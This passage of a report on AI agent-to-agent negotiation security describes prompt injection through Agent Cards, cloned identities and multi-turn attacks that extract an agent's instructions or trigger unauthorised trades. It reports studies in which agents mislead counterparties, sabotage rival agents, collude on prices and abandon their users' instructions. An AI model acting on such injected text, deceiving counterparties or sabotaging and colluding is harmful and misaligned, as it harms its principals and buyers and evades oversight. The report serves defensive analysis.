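| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 16.5% |

The models ran with little or no reasoning and without extra safeguards, so a well-protected agent should do better. The two kinds of attack also had different success criteria, so the exact gap is uncertain. The pattern is still worrying for negotiation, where a small change to the task can be worth a lot of money. An injected instruction to accept delivery on 1 April instead of 1 March would look like ordinary business, and a mandate that limits only quantity and total price would allow it.

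### False and misleading identities

An attacker can also get the buyer's agent to deal with the wrong company. In *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) compared the risks of A2A, MCP, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol. They identified twelve weaknesses, including weak identity checks and missing limits on traffic. They scored the likelihood and impact of each from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two, counting 6 or 9 as high risk. No protocol had a low risk throughout. A2A came out in the middle, mainly because it uses ordinary web logins, which limit how far an attacker can get.

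These scores are expert judgements that Anbiaee and colleagues based on specifications and design documents, because the protocols were too new for incident data. One judgement is already out of date, since they treat Agent Cards as unsigned but A2A 1.0 lets providers sign them.

Their one experiment was on MCP. Two servers offered a payment tool with the same name, and one server belonged to an attacker. A client that took the first match used the attacker's tool in all 100 trials when the attacker's server was listed first. When the attacker copied the genuine tool's description and the client broke ties at random, it used the wrong tool in 52 of 100 trials. These results follow almost directly from the selection rules, but they confirm that MCP itself didn't prevent the wrong choice.

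The closest equivalent in A2A is a cloned Agent Card. *Safeguarding AI Agents* (Fu, Chen and colleagues) describes how an attacker could copy a company's card, keep its name and skills almost unchanged, and change the address. The buyer's agent would then send its offers, and perhaps its login credentials, to the attacker.

Security researchers have demonstrated two other attacks through cards. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) hid instructions in a card's text, which can take effect when the client's software passes that text to its language model. In LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle*, a card exaggerated its agent's abilities so that a host agent would choose that agent for every task and send it the user's data. A sensor seller could use either method to win an order before any bargaining began. Bidders in Contract Net could also have exaggerated their abilities.

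A signature check can expose a clone, but not a real company that makes exaggerated claims or hides instructions in its own card. To guard against such a company, the buyer can keep a list of approved suppliers, compare binding quotes, and withhold the card descriptions from the model that makes decisions. The support for these precautions comes mainly from how the attacks work, because the demonstrations measured attacks more than defences.

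A trusted supplier can also turn hostile, most likely because someone has broken into its systems. Its agent would still pass every identity check until the supplier withdrew the stolen credentials. Even then, an A2A client learns that a card has changed only when it fetches it again. Fu and colleagues suggest a separate channel for urgent changes. A buyer can protect itself by fetching the card before each purchase and accepting only short-lived login tokens. Anbiaee and colleagues point out that A2A sets no strict limit on how long a token lasts, so a thief could use a stolen one for a long time.

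### Attacks spread over many messages

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack that unfolds over a conversation. A financial assistant asked another agent for market news over A2A. Before answering, the other agent asked a series of harmless-looking questions, and the assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its tools and its user's earlier conversation. In a second demonstration, hidden instructions led the assistant to buy ten shares that its user had not asked for. A typical user would have seen only the final news summary.

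Unit 42 attributes the problem to agents' trust in each other, not to a flaw in A2A. The problem would affect any protocol in which agents remember a conversation.

One defence is for the client to record the purpose of the conversation at the start, check each new message against it, and end the session if the messages drift too far. This should work against a request to buy shares in the middle of a news briefing, but it would be much weaker in a price negotiation, where a question about the buyer's budget is relevant. Gong and colleagues found high success rates for small changes to a task, which suggests the same weakness.

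### Repeated messages, borrowed authority and floods

The evidence for replay attacks on A2A is still theoretical, but software has to handle repeated messages anyway. A2A agents can notify a client when a task changes, and the specification allows them to deliver the same notification twice, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide to version 1.0. If a buyer's software paid whenever it received a notice of completion, a legitimate duplicate could make it pay $17,750 twice. The software should record which notifications it has processed and ignore repeats. Using a separate secret for each task would also make it harder for outsiders to forge notifications.

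Outsiders might also guess task identifiers. An agent should give the same answer whether a task doesn't exist or belongs to someone else. Otherwise, a rival could find out which deals were under way.

When a request passes through several agents, the last one may lack information about what the first principal allowed. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a traveller's login permits hotel bookings but not flights. An attacker injects an instruction into the agent coordinating the trip, and the flight agent books a flight because it trusts the coordinator. The flight agent can prevent this by checking the traveller's own permissions. In the sensor chain, the seller's agent can't easily do the same, because the broker has no standard way to pass on proof of the thermostat maker's authority.

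A2A has two rules that limit the damage if each company's software follows them. An agent must not treat a request for authorisation as permission to act, and must not assume that a credential received at one pause in a task also covers later messages. For example, if the manager approves the price at one pause, the agent can't use that approval to change supplier at the next.

Even without cleverly worded messages, an attacker could flood a seller's agent with thousands of tasks or connections, leaving it too busy to answer real customers. If the seller's offer is about to expire, a rival would need to block the agent for only a few hours. Each fake enquiry may also make the seller pay for a reply from its language model. Fu et al. and Anbiaee et al. both identify this risk, though neither reports an actual flood on A2A. The standard defence on the web is to limit each customer's open tasks,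 which should work here if an attacker can't easily create new accounts.

### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

Telling an agent to be more careful can make it less useful. When Liu tested Qwen3.5-9B with cautious instructions based on Li and Shi's work, the agent failed its principal less often, but its deal rate fell from 59% to 26%. The share of negotiations that ended correctly and without a breach fell by 7 percentage points.

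A more reliable approach is to assume that the model will sometimes follow a hostile instruction and to restrict what it can then do. Structured offers help because a number in a price field can't carry an instruction. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), agents propose, accept or reject prices in a fixed format. But the format also includes a public text message, which a hostile agent could use to send instructions. To prevent this, the buyer's software would have to discard the text or keep it away from the model that makes decisions. Liang and Xu's number-only negotiations suggest that this is possible for simple purchases.

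If the buyer needs the text, it can split the work between two components. One is a model that reads the seller's message and copies the price, quantity and delivery date into a form. The other, which could be ordinary code, stores the $40 ceiling and chooses the next offer. Even if a hostile message completely fools the model, the model can't reveal the ceiling because it never receives it. It could still fill in the form incorrectly, so the software should compare the final terms with the seller's signed order.

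Several general defences for AI agents use similar ideas. Gong and colleagues explain that CaMeL separates trusted instructions from untrusted data and restricts where information may go. Progent checks each action against written rules. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft has developed FIDES, which also controls the flow of information outside the model. Liu did not test a divided agent in negotiation, so the argument for using one here is based on its design.

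Better evidence supports putting spending limits in ordinary code. Liu added a code check to the actions that bind the principal, and this removed nearly all unauthorised deals. It didn't reduce leaks, because the check didn't cover messages. A filter could block any outgoing message that contains the number 40, but it would miss the same amount expressed another way and might block a harmless reference to 40 boxes.

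Human approval adds another check. Unit 42 recommends requesting it through a confirmation screen or phone notification that is outside any language model's control, as AP2's trusted screen is. If only orders above $10,000 need the manager's approval, an attacker could avoid it by persuading the agent to place two orders of $9,750, each for 250 sensors at $39. The limit should therefore apply to the total over a week or month as well as to each order.

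The table shows how these defences would work in the sensor example.

| What the attacker gets the agent to do | Model that reads messages doesn't know the ceiling | Code checks the limits | Manager approves the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the $40 ceiling | Prevents it | No effect | No effect |
| Accept a price of $60 | No effect | Prevents it | Prevents it if the manager reads the total |
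| Accept delivery on 1 April | No effect | Prevents it if the code checks dates | Prevents it if the manager reads the date |
| Accept $39.90 when the seller would take $36 | Little effect | No effect | Helps only if the manager knows the market |

It might also help if the agents could find out whether a deal was possible before they started negotiating. In one version of the bargaining game in *Who Should Know What?*, a verifier confirms, without revealing either side's limit, that some price would benefit both. A dishonest seller could submit a series of false floors to find the buyer's ceiling. If the seller knew that the ceiling was between $31 and $51, it could find it to within a dollar from five yes-or-no answers. The verifier should therefore accept only one limit from each side.

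### What the offers give away

Even an agent that never follows a hostile instruction can reveal its ceiling through its offers. Suppose the buyer's agent offers $31, $32 and $33 in the first three of ten rounds. If the seller knows that the agent raises its offer by the same amount each round and reaches its ceiling in the last round, the seller can work out that the ceiling is $40.

In *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, Rani (2026) simulated 3,000 negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000. Programs that had learned from earlier negotiations could estimate a buyer's budget to within about $300 in 82–83% of cases, compared with about 10% for guessing. When Rani added random changes to the offers, larger in the early rounds and smaller towards the end, the programs' success rate fell to between 33% and 40%.

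With this protection, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 97.0% to 90.4%, and the talks took about 43% longer. The final price rose from 89.0% to 90.8% of the buyer's budget, which Rani counts as a slight improvement even though the buyer paid more. For a buyer with a budget of $40 per sensor, the price would rise from $35.60 to $36.32, or $360 more on 500 sensors.

The benefit may also be smaller in practice. The programs in Rani's main test had learned from buyers that didn't randomise their offers, and a program trained on randomised offers would probably do better. A seller that dealt with the same buyer every month could average out much of the randomness. Giving the agent a limit below the buyer's real ceiling would also help.

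### Incidents so far

The attacks described here all come from tests, demonstrations and analyses of specifications, not from confirmed incidents between two companies. Unit 42 wrote in October 2025 that it had not seen its attack in real use.

This is only weak evidence that companies are safe. Few companies' agents negotiate with each other yet, so attackers have had little to gain. A successful attack could also be hard to notice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* stresses that an agent can carry out a harmful action and then give its user a final answer that shows no sign of it.

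## Lies, broken promises and collusion, 2025 to 2026

A seller's agent can cheat without hijacking the buyer's model. It can invent a rival customer, accept an order and then drop it, or quietly match other sellers' prices, all in valid messages from a verified address. Signature checks and spending limits catch almost none of this. An agent is deterred from cheating when it stands to lose more than it would gain, which depends on whether anyone can catch it and whether it needs to trade again.

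### False claims and broken promises

Language models mislead each other in negotiations even without being told to. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba by having each bargain over groceries with a copy of itself. The agents had up to six rounds, and in each round both sent a message and a price at the same time. They traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price reached the seller's. In some runs, only one agent knew both sides' limits. Another model, which saw everything, rated that agent's honesty about its own limit from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full openness, even to its own disadvantage).

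All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. In one run, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have accepted $1.29 for a bag of rice called $1.95 a "fair price". A second judge from another vendor ranked the experiments in almost the same order, but it distinguished misleading statements from lies differently, so the exact scores mean little.

The deception didn't help the agents that used it. When only the Sonnet 4.6 seller knew both sides' limits, the buyer took 70% of the gain. Agents that didn't know the other side's limit opened with demands beyond it about two-thirds of the time, and the better-informed agents conceded.

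Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own gain in negotiations. It got better prices, but its honesty score fell by 0.35 as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller, although the training did not reward lying. One trained seller pushed the average price above the untrained buyer's limit, so the average deal left the buyer worse off than no deal. When the model was trained in both roles together, it closed fewer deals and wasted up to 14% more of the possible gain. The evidence comes from one small model with its reasoning switched off, but a vendor that sells negotiating agents on their results has an obvious reason to train them this way.

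*PieArena* also found that agents that lied more than their counterparties tended to take a slightly larger share of the gain in 3,270 negotiations over several issues. A typical difference in lying was associated with a share about 1.9 percentage points larger, or $84 of the $4,500 gain in the sensor deal.

Other kinds of cheating are harder to measure. A buyer's agent might falsely claim that another supplier has quoted $33. The seller could ask to see the signed quote, but sellers can keep prices up more easily when they see each other's quotes. A seller's agent can also stall without saying anything false. If each day of delay costs the buyer's factory $2,000, the agent can answer slowly until the buyer gives in. A deadline and a second supplier protect the buyer from stalling better than any rule about honesty.

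An agent can also renege. Suppose the buyer's agent accepts $35.50, finds another seller at $34 and cancels. It saves $750, so only a cancellation fee above $750 would stop it. There is little direct evidence on how often agents renege. The closest is a repeated game described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), where each agent could cooperate or defect. The agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy, defected at the same time and did badly.

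### Sabotage and truces

Agents with conflicting orders can do worse than lie. Anthropic told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Anthropic watched for four hours and ran the test 120 times for each of several models.

All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival processes, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work. In some runs, one agent locked the others out or all but one gave up. In others, the agents agreed to a truce or never settled the conflict. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unresolved.

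The agents that made peace recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They explained their goals, removed their malicious code and asked for a human. But the 98% figure slightly overstates how peaceful the Mythos models were, because they often locked the others out first and restored their access later. Between companies, restoring access later would do little for a seller that had already missed a delivery.

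Agents from different companies rarely have administrator rights on each other's machines, so most could not fight this way. Agents can also harm a principal by settling a dispute peacefully. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a speed contest to choose the programming language. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. A purchasing agent that settled a dispute like this could commit its company to a supplier that nobody there had chosen.

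Agents have also cooperated against outsiders in real incidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company, and Anthropic agents that coordinated while pressing an open-source maintainer to accept malware. Neither incident was a negotiation, and each involved agents from only one vendor.

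### Poor coordination without cheating

Agents that share a goal may still get in each other's way. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes, but these often conflicted and few reached the finished program. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

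Groups did better when the work could be split into independent parts. In a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, 45 coordinating Mythos Preview agents found 266, while agents working separately found 21. However, the group processed about four times as much text and searched more widely. The cost per flaw was similar in the code that both searched.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same moment. In one run, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. When agents shared a job queue and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million, of which the system accepted 117. Many buyers' agents running on one model could similarly swamp a sensor supplier after a price cut. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on common practices, but sellers' agents could use it to agree on prices.

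### Explicit agreement and parallel pricing

Anthropic tested for collusion among three to eight sellers' agents that had identical costs and each aimed to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". With no direct channels, they still colluded by watching a public listings board and matching each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic did not report what share of runs ended in collusion.

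Suppose three sensor suppliers could all make a profit at $33. In an explicit agreement, their agents promise each other not to go below $38. In parallel pricing, the agents make no promises, but each sees the others at $38 and keeps its own price there because it expects them to match any cut. Either way, the buyer pays $2,500 more for 500 sensors than it would at $33.

Under competition law, whether coordination through software is illegal depends on how it happens. *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by the CMA, the British competition authority, says that using software to carry out an explicit agreement is clearly illegal. In a 2016 case, two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other and used pricing software to keep to the deal. Sellers can also collude through a shared pricing service that has each firm's confidential data, even if they never contact each other. But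 as the law firm Linklaters explains, purely parallel conduct is not unlawful in itself.

Parallel pricing varies greatly between models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested four agents that sold similar products for 200 rounds without any communication. The agents ran on the cheapest models from four vendors and saw only past prices and their own results. Each unit cost 1.00 to make. Full competition would have led to a price of 1.33, and a cartel that maximised joint profit would have charged 2.05. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit such a cartel would make over full competition, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT agents captured none because they priced above the cartel's level and lost sales, so customers didn't benefit from their lower profits.

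Mixing vendors did not reliably reduce collusion. Mixed markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than the single-model markets of the models they combined. Only the market with one agent from each vendor was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini gained less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it, so a regulator that punished the first agent to raise its price would penalize the colluder that profited least.

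*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for optimism. Two patient agents running on DeepSeek-R1 set prices 22% above the competitive level. This markup fell to 10% when one agent cared only about short-term profit, and to 7% when one saw less market data. It was 36% with three sellers but 3% with five. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one had little effect. Differences in sellers' goals and data therefore seem to protect buyers better than differences in their models.

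### Rules that agents follow only under penalty

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found that forbidding collusion in agents' instructions did not reliably reduce it. The test used a market where two firms could collude by each leaving one product to the other.

Penalties worked much better. In another version, a separate program watched the market, opened a case when results looked coordinated, and imposed sanctions from a published list. It recorded each step in a log that it could add to but not edit. Severe collusion fell from 45 of 90 runs (50%) to 5 of 90 (5.6%). The system needs an enforcer that can see the whole market and penalise every seller, such as a marketplace operator. An enforcer also risks punishing honest sellers, since competition can lead firms with the same costs to charge the same price.

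Inspecting the agents is a weaker safeguard. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that prices can depend on how a company connects a model to the market. Agents that set a price every round after seeing their rivals' past prices kept prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and updated less often moved towards competitive prices. An auditor who checks only the model and its prompt would miss the effect of this setup. Reading an agent's written reasoning is not enough either, because Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, found that models can collude whether or not their reasoning matches what they do.

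The CMA advises companies to consider explicit bans on collusion and to test how their agents respond to different wordings. A ban is easy to add, but the results from *Institutional AI* suggest that a company shouldn't rely on it. It would be better to test the whole system against simulated rivals, using the kind of data it will receive in use, and measure the resulting prices.

### When honesty pays

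A buyer can penalize a seller that cheats by no longer buying from it, without involving an authority. The threat works if the seller values the future trade enough.

Let *v* be the seller's gain from each honest order and *G* the extra it can make by cheating once. Let *δ* be the value today of a dollar of profit from the next order, allowing for the chance that the order never comes. If the seller stays honest, it expects

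*v* + *δv* + *δ*²*v* + … = *v*/(1 − *δ*)

If it cheats and the buyer leaves for good, it gets *v* + *G*. Honesty therefore pays when

*G* < *δv*/(1 − *δ*)

The right-hand side is the value of all future trade. If the buyer discovers the cheating with probability *q*, the seller risks only a fraction *q* of that value, and the condition becomes *G* < *qδv*/(1 − *δ*).

Suppose the buyer orders 500 sensors every month at $35.50 and pays in advance. The seller gains $2,250 an order. If there is a 10% chance each month that the trade ends for some other reason, *δ* is about 0.9, and future trade is worth 0.9 × $2,250/0.1 = $20,250. The chances of discovery in this table are illustrative.

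| What the seller does | One-time gain | Chance of discovery | Expected loss of future trade | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the money and ships nothing | $15,500 | 100% | $20,250 | No |
| Ships sensors that cost it $6 less each | $3,000 | 50% | $10,125 | No |
| Claims a floor of $37 and gets $38.50 | $1,500 | 5% | $1,013 | Yes |

The seller that ships nothing gains $15,500 because it keeps 500 sensors that it values at $31 each. Lying about its minimum price gains the seller far less, but is still profitable because the buyer will probably never find out.

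If the chance of another order falls to 80%, future trade is worth only $9,000, and the seller gains more by keeping the money than by delivering. Even with $20,250 of future trade at stake, the seller gains by cheating on any prepaid order above about 650 sensors. This explains the "last-mile betrayal" that Reid and colleagues warned about, in which a seller fills small orders faithfully and then disappears with the payment for a large one.

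The buyer also has to carry out its threat to leave. If it has no other supplier, leaving costs it $2,250 a month too, and the seller may guess that it will stay. People do punish sellers they feel have treated them badly. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field experiment in which customers who saw deep discounts on items they had recently bought at a higher price ordered 14.8% less over the next 28 months. A buyer's agent will do this only if it keeps records of past deals and has instructions to use them.

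The same condition explains why sellers can keep prices high without talking. In Lee's market, a seller at the cartel price earns 0.20 a round. It can earn 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50, but if the others then compete fully, everyone earns only 0.08 a round from then on. The cut doesn't pay if *δ* is above about 0.54. Long relationships therefore help buyers by keeping each seller honest, but they also make it easier for sellers to keep prices high together.

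### Returning under a new name

All this assumes that a seller caught cheating can't return under a new identity. Xie shows that if it can, the penalty for cheating can't exceed the cost of the new identity. Suppose a new company name, web address and Agent Card cost $200. The seller can then take the buyer's $17,750, ship nothing and apply for the next order under a new name. It risks $200 instead of $20,250, so all three kinds of cheating in the table become profitable if discovery is the only risk.

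Buyers can make a new name less valuable by treating newcomers worse. If every new seller has to accept $33 a sensor for its first year, it earns $1,250 less a month than an established one. At a *δ* of 0.9, this adds about $8,070 to the cost of a new identity. That would deter a seller from shipping cheaper sensors, but not from keeping the $15,500. Honest newcomers would lose the same income because of other sellers' fraud, and some would never enter the market.

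A shared reputation system also strengthens the threat. If 20 similar buyers see each other's reports, a seller that cheats one of them risks 20 times as much future trade. But a seller can use many false identities to praise itself, and a rival can post false complaints. Xie notes that an unfair bad report does more harm when a seller's reputation follows it everywhere. Reports tied to signed orders and receipts would be harder to fake.

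For trucks, the maker's reputation is the useful one, because two particular trucks may never meet again, but trucks of the two makes meet every day. Other vehicles can't keep a record of a truck's behavior because its identifiers change often to protect the driver's privacy. Only an authority that can link several reports to one vehicle or make could keep such a record.

### Deposits and escrow

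A deposit works even between strangers. The seller leaves money with a third party and loses it if the buyer proves a breach, and it can't get the money back by changing its name. With no future trade at stake, the deposit has to be larger than *G*/*q*. That is more than $15,500 for a seller that might ship nothing, and more than $6,000 for one that might ship cheaper sensors with an even chance of discovery. For the false floor, the deposit would have to be more than $30,000, which is much more than the whole order is worth, and someone would still have to prove the lie. Large deposits also tie up money, and a small honest supplier may not have enough.

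With escrow, a third party holds the buyer's $17,750 until the sensors arrive, so the seller gains nothing by failing to ship them. But the protection depends on the test for releasing the money. If the carrier's delivery record is enough, the seller can send cheap sensors and still be paid. If the buyer's word is enough, the buyer can falsely report a fault and keep both the sensors and the money. An independent laboratory could test a sample, which makes sense for an $18,000 order but probably not for a $200 one.

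Signed logs make deposits and escrow more useful because they prove what each side promised. This is the practical benefit of the public commitments Singh proposed in the 1990s. The log proves that the seller promised an accuracy of 0.1 degrees, and the laboratory can show whether the sensors meet it.

### Proof has to cover the fact in dispute

Attestation is evidence, usually cryptographic, that a claim about an agent or its rules is true. For example, a seller might attest that its agent ran a particular pricing program on particular data. Xie uses a mathematical model to show when attestation helps.

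In the model, the seller's agent promises to leave the buyer a share *η* of the product's value, as the seller's agent estimates it. The buyer's agent insists on a share *σ* of the value by its own estimate. If the estimates are *m*<sub>S</sub> and *m*<sub>B</sub>, they can trade only if

(1 − *η*)*m*<sub>S</sub> ≤ (1 − *σ*)*m*<sub>B</sub>

Suppose both companies think the buyer should pay 10% less than a sensor is worth to it. The seller's agent thinks the sensor is worth $42 to the buyer, so it asks for $37.80. The buyer's agent thinks it is worth $40, so it will pay at most $36. The agents don't reach a deal, although both follow the same fairness rule and neither has lied.

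The two agents disagree about what the sensor is worth. The seller could now prove that its agent applied the 10% rule correctly, but this would not change the buyer's agent's position, because it never disputed that. If the seller instead proves that its estimate rests on genuine test data showing a longer working life, the buyer's agent may raise its own estimate. If it raised its estimate to $42, it would accept a price of $37.80.

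| Why there is no deal | Proof that the agent followed its pricing rule | Proof of the data behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's agent values a sensor at $42, the buyer's at $40 | No effect | Can restore the deal |
| The buyer suspects that the seller secretly ignored its rule | Can restore the deal | No effect |
| Both say $40, but the seller leaves 5% and the buyer wants 10% | No effect | No effect |

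Proof can also change the instructions that companies give their agents. In one of Xie's numerical examples, a buyer that can't check the seller's rule sets a strict limit, and the seller prices aggressively. Once the seller can prove restraint, the seller does better by holding back and the buyer does better by relaxing its limit. Xie chose the numbers to show that this can happen, so the example isn't evidence of how often it would. Proof doesn't always help the buyer, because evidence that a sensor is worth more can lead the buyer to pay more.

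Attestation can't expose the false floor. The seller could prove that its agent's settings contain a floor of $37, but the seller typed in that figure. Likewise, attestation can show that a truck runs certified software, but the truck can still report a wrong braking figure because a brake disc is worn.

### Will well-trained agents be honest with strangers?

Reputation, deposits and attestation don't stop an agent from lying about its price floor, because nobody can check what the floor is. An agent that was honest by nature would not need checking. A few vendors supply most of the models, so training these models to be honest could improve millions of negotiations at once. A vendor also has more to lose than any one seller, since a reputation for lying would affect every deal its model negotiates. The truces that Mythos 5 reached with its copies suggest that newer models can handle conflicts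 much better than older ones.

So far, the evidence on honesty is discouraging. The five models that misled their counterparties over groceries were ordinary commercial or open models without special training for profit. Claude Opus 4.7, from a company that puts a lot of effort into safety, had the lowest average score. The truces involved copies of one model, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would treat an unfamiliar agent from another vendor. A principal can also always choose a model trained to win, and an honest agent has no way to show over A2A that it is honest.

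An honest agent may lose out to dishonest ones. In *PieArena*, agents with a better reputation than their counterparties took a smaller share of the gain, by about 1.8 percentage points for a typical difference in reputation. The trained seller that pushed prices past the buyer's limit was facing a buyer without such training. Trust is part of the problem, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues rated the less-informed agents as slightly too ready to believe what they were told.

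Newer models are better at spotting lies. Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might lie, but the reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted true reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A sensor buyer usually has fewer chances to compare claims, because only the seller knows the lowest price it will accept.

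Agents should not distrust every claim, because they also need to believe true ones that nobody else confirms. In another test, Anthropic gave four agents facts that pointed to the right choice when combined, but the facts all four shared pointed to the wrong one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17–36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. In a negotiation, a buyer's agent that distrusted everything could reject a seller's accurate warning that a sensor won't work in the cold.

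An honest agent doesn't have to reveal everything, which removes much of the risk of exploitation. The buyer's agent can decline to state its ceiling instead of giving a false one, a tactic that worked well for the simple rule-based agent in Liu's tests. It can also ignore claims it can't check, such as the seller's floor, and ask for evidence of claims that would change its decision, such as the sensor's accuracy. It might still pay $38 to a good bluffer, but it won't pay more than the sensors are worth to its principal.

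## Who sets the rules and who is liable, 2025 to 2026

The companies that govern the A2A protocol decide how agents exchange messages, while legislatures and courts decide whether a deal binds the companies behind the agents. There are no common rules yet for how agents may behave while they bargain. For example, A2A does not prevent a seller's agent from bluffing about its lowest price, and the companies that govern it have not tried to prevent this. Anthropic has reportedly begun asking lawyers what rules should apply to agents' bargaining.

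| Question | Who decides | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| What does an A2A message look like? | A committee of eight technology companies | Companies that choose to use A2A |
| Which fields does an offer have? | Anyone who publishes an extension | Companies that adopt the extension |
| May an agent bluff, stall or press for a quick answer? | Each vendor and principal, and sometimes a marketplace | Whoever accepted their terms |
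| Does the deal bind the two companies? | Legislatures and courts | Everyone |

### How A2A left Google

When Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, the protocol competed with IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), which had launched in March 2025, a month before A2A. In August, Blair and Segal (2025) announced in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* that the protocols would merge. IBM's team wound down work on ACP, promised guides for moving to A2A, and brought its technology to the A2A project. IBM also joined A2A's steering committee.

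In August 2026 A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a newer body within the Linux Foundation that also hosts MCP. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that housing the two protocols together could make it easier for companies to choose AI providers on cost and performance. The foundation's own *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) argues for the move on the grounds that A2A's backers include direct competitors, who will stay together only if none of them controls the protocol. That seems right, since SAP would have little reason to build on a protocol that Google could change to suit its own cloud service.

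### Who votes and who pays

The A2A project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* assigns technical decisions to a steering committee with eight seats, one each for Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. The committee tries to reach consensus before it votes. At a meeting, at least half the members must be present and a majority of those present decides, so three companies can carry a decision if only four attend. In an electronic vote, five companies must vote in favor.

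The eight-seat arrangement is temporary. The committee is supposed to choose a permanent make-up, by election or another method, to take effect 18 months after the project began. Counting from the Linux Foundation's launch of the project on June 23, 2025, that would be December 23, 2026, though the committee can pick another date.

Under the governance rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), members are individuals, not companies, and a few lead maintainers make the final decisions. This probably allows faster and more coherent changes, but a company cannot vote against a decision it dislikes.

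Both projects sit under the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which Techzine describes as having a Governing Board that handles strategy, budget and membership policy, and a Technical Committee that approves projects. Members that pay more get more representation. Platinum members pay $350,000 for a guaranteed board seat, and all eight places are taken. Each also has one representative on the Technical Committee, according to Nalley (2026) in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*. Gold members pay $200,000 and elect a shared board representative. Silver dues depend on headcount, from $5,000 for a company with fewer than 100 employees to $75,000 for one with at least 5,000. Companies that don't already belong to the Linux Foundation pay $5,000 to $20,000 more than these prices.

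Anthropic and OpenAI are founding Platinum members of the foundation but have no vote on A2A's steering committee. Cisco, IBM, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow vote on the committee but are not founding Platinum members. Only Amazon, Google and Microsoft have a guaranteed place in both groups.

Most of the companies that would use these agents have no such place. The thermostat maker could become a Silver member and join working groups on subjects such as agentic commerce and identity. It could also attend steering committee meetings, which are meant to be open to the public, but couldn't vote in them. An approved non-profit, such as a consumer group, can join the AAIF for free as an Associate member, but Associates have no voting rights. The foundation had 190 members by May 2026, far more than can vote, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026).

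### How a bargaining standard could become official

A2A needs an extension to have standard fields for offers and acceptances. The Agentic AI Foundation argues that domain rules belong in extensions because adding them all to the core would make A2A harder to implement and slower to change. The Universal Commerce Protocol already takes this approach for checkout, defining how agents exchange structured data inside A2A messages.

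The A2A project's *Extension and Protocol Binding Governance* sets out the steps. Suppose a group of sensor suppliers wrote an extension with fields for price, quantity, delivery date and expiry:

1. They open a public proposal that explains why the core protocol can't do the job.
2. One of A2A's maintainers, the people allowed to change its files, agrees to sponsor it and creates an experimental version.
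3. The suppliers build at least one implementation good enough for real use, document it, and show that other companies have adopted it or are interested.
4. The steering committee votes by its usual rules.

The suppliers could also publish the extension on their own, without seeking official status. Official status would bring a recommendation from the committee, but no company would have to implement the extension, and A2A's official toolkits could leave it out. The hard part would be persuading buyers to use the same extension, which a vote can't do.

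### Work at the IETF, W3C and NIST

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has been deciding whether to write them for AI agents. In March 2026 it held a session to survey the field. The Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* describes the session as an attempt to coordinate existing initiatives. In July the IETF considered three proposals for new work. Forkast reports that one was deferred, another ended quietly, and the third, agentproto, won support.

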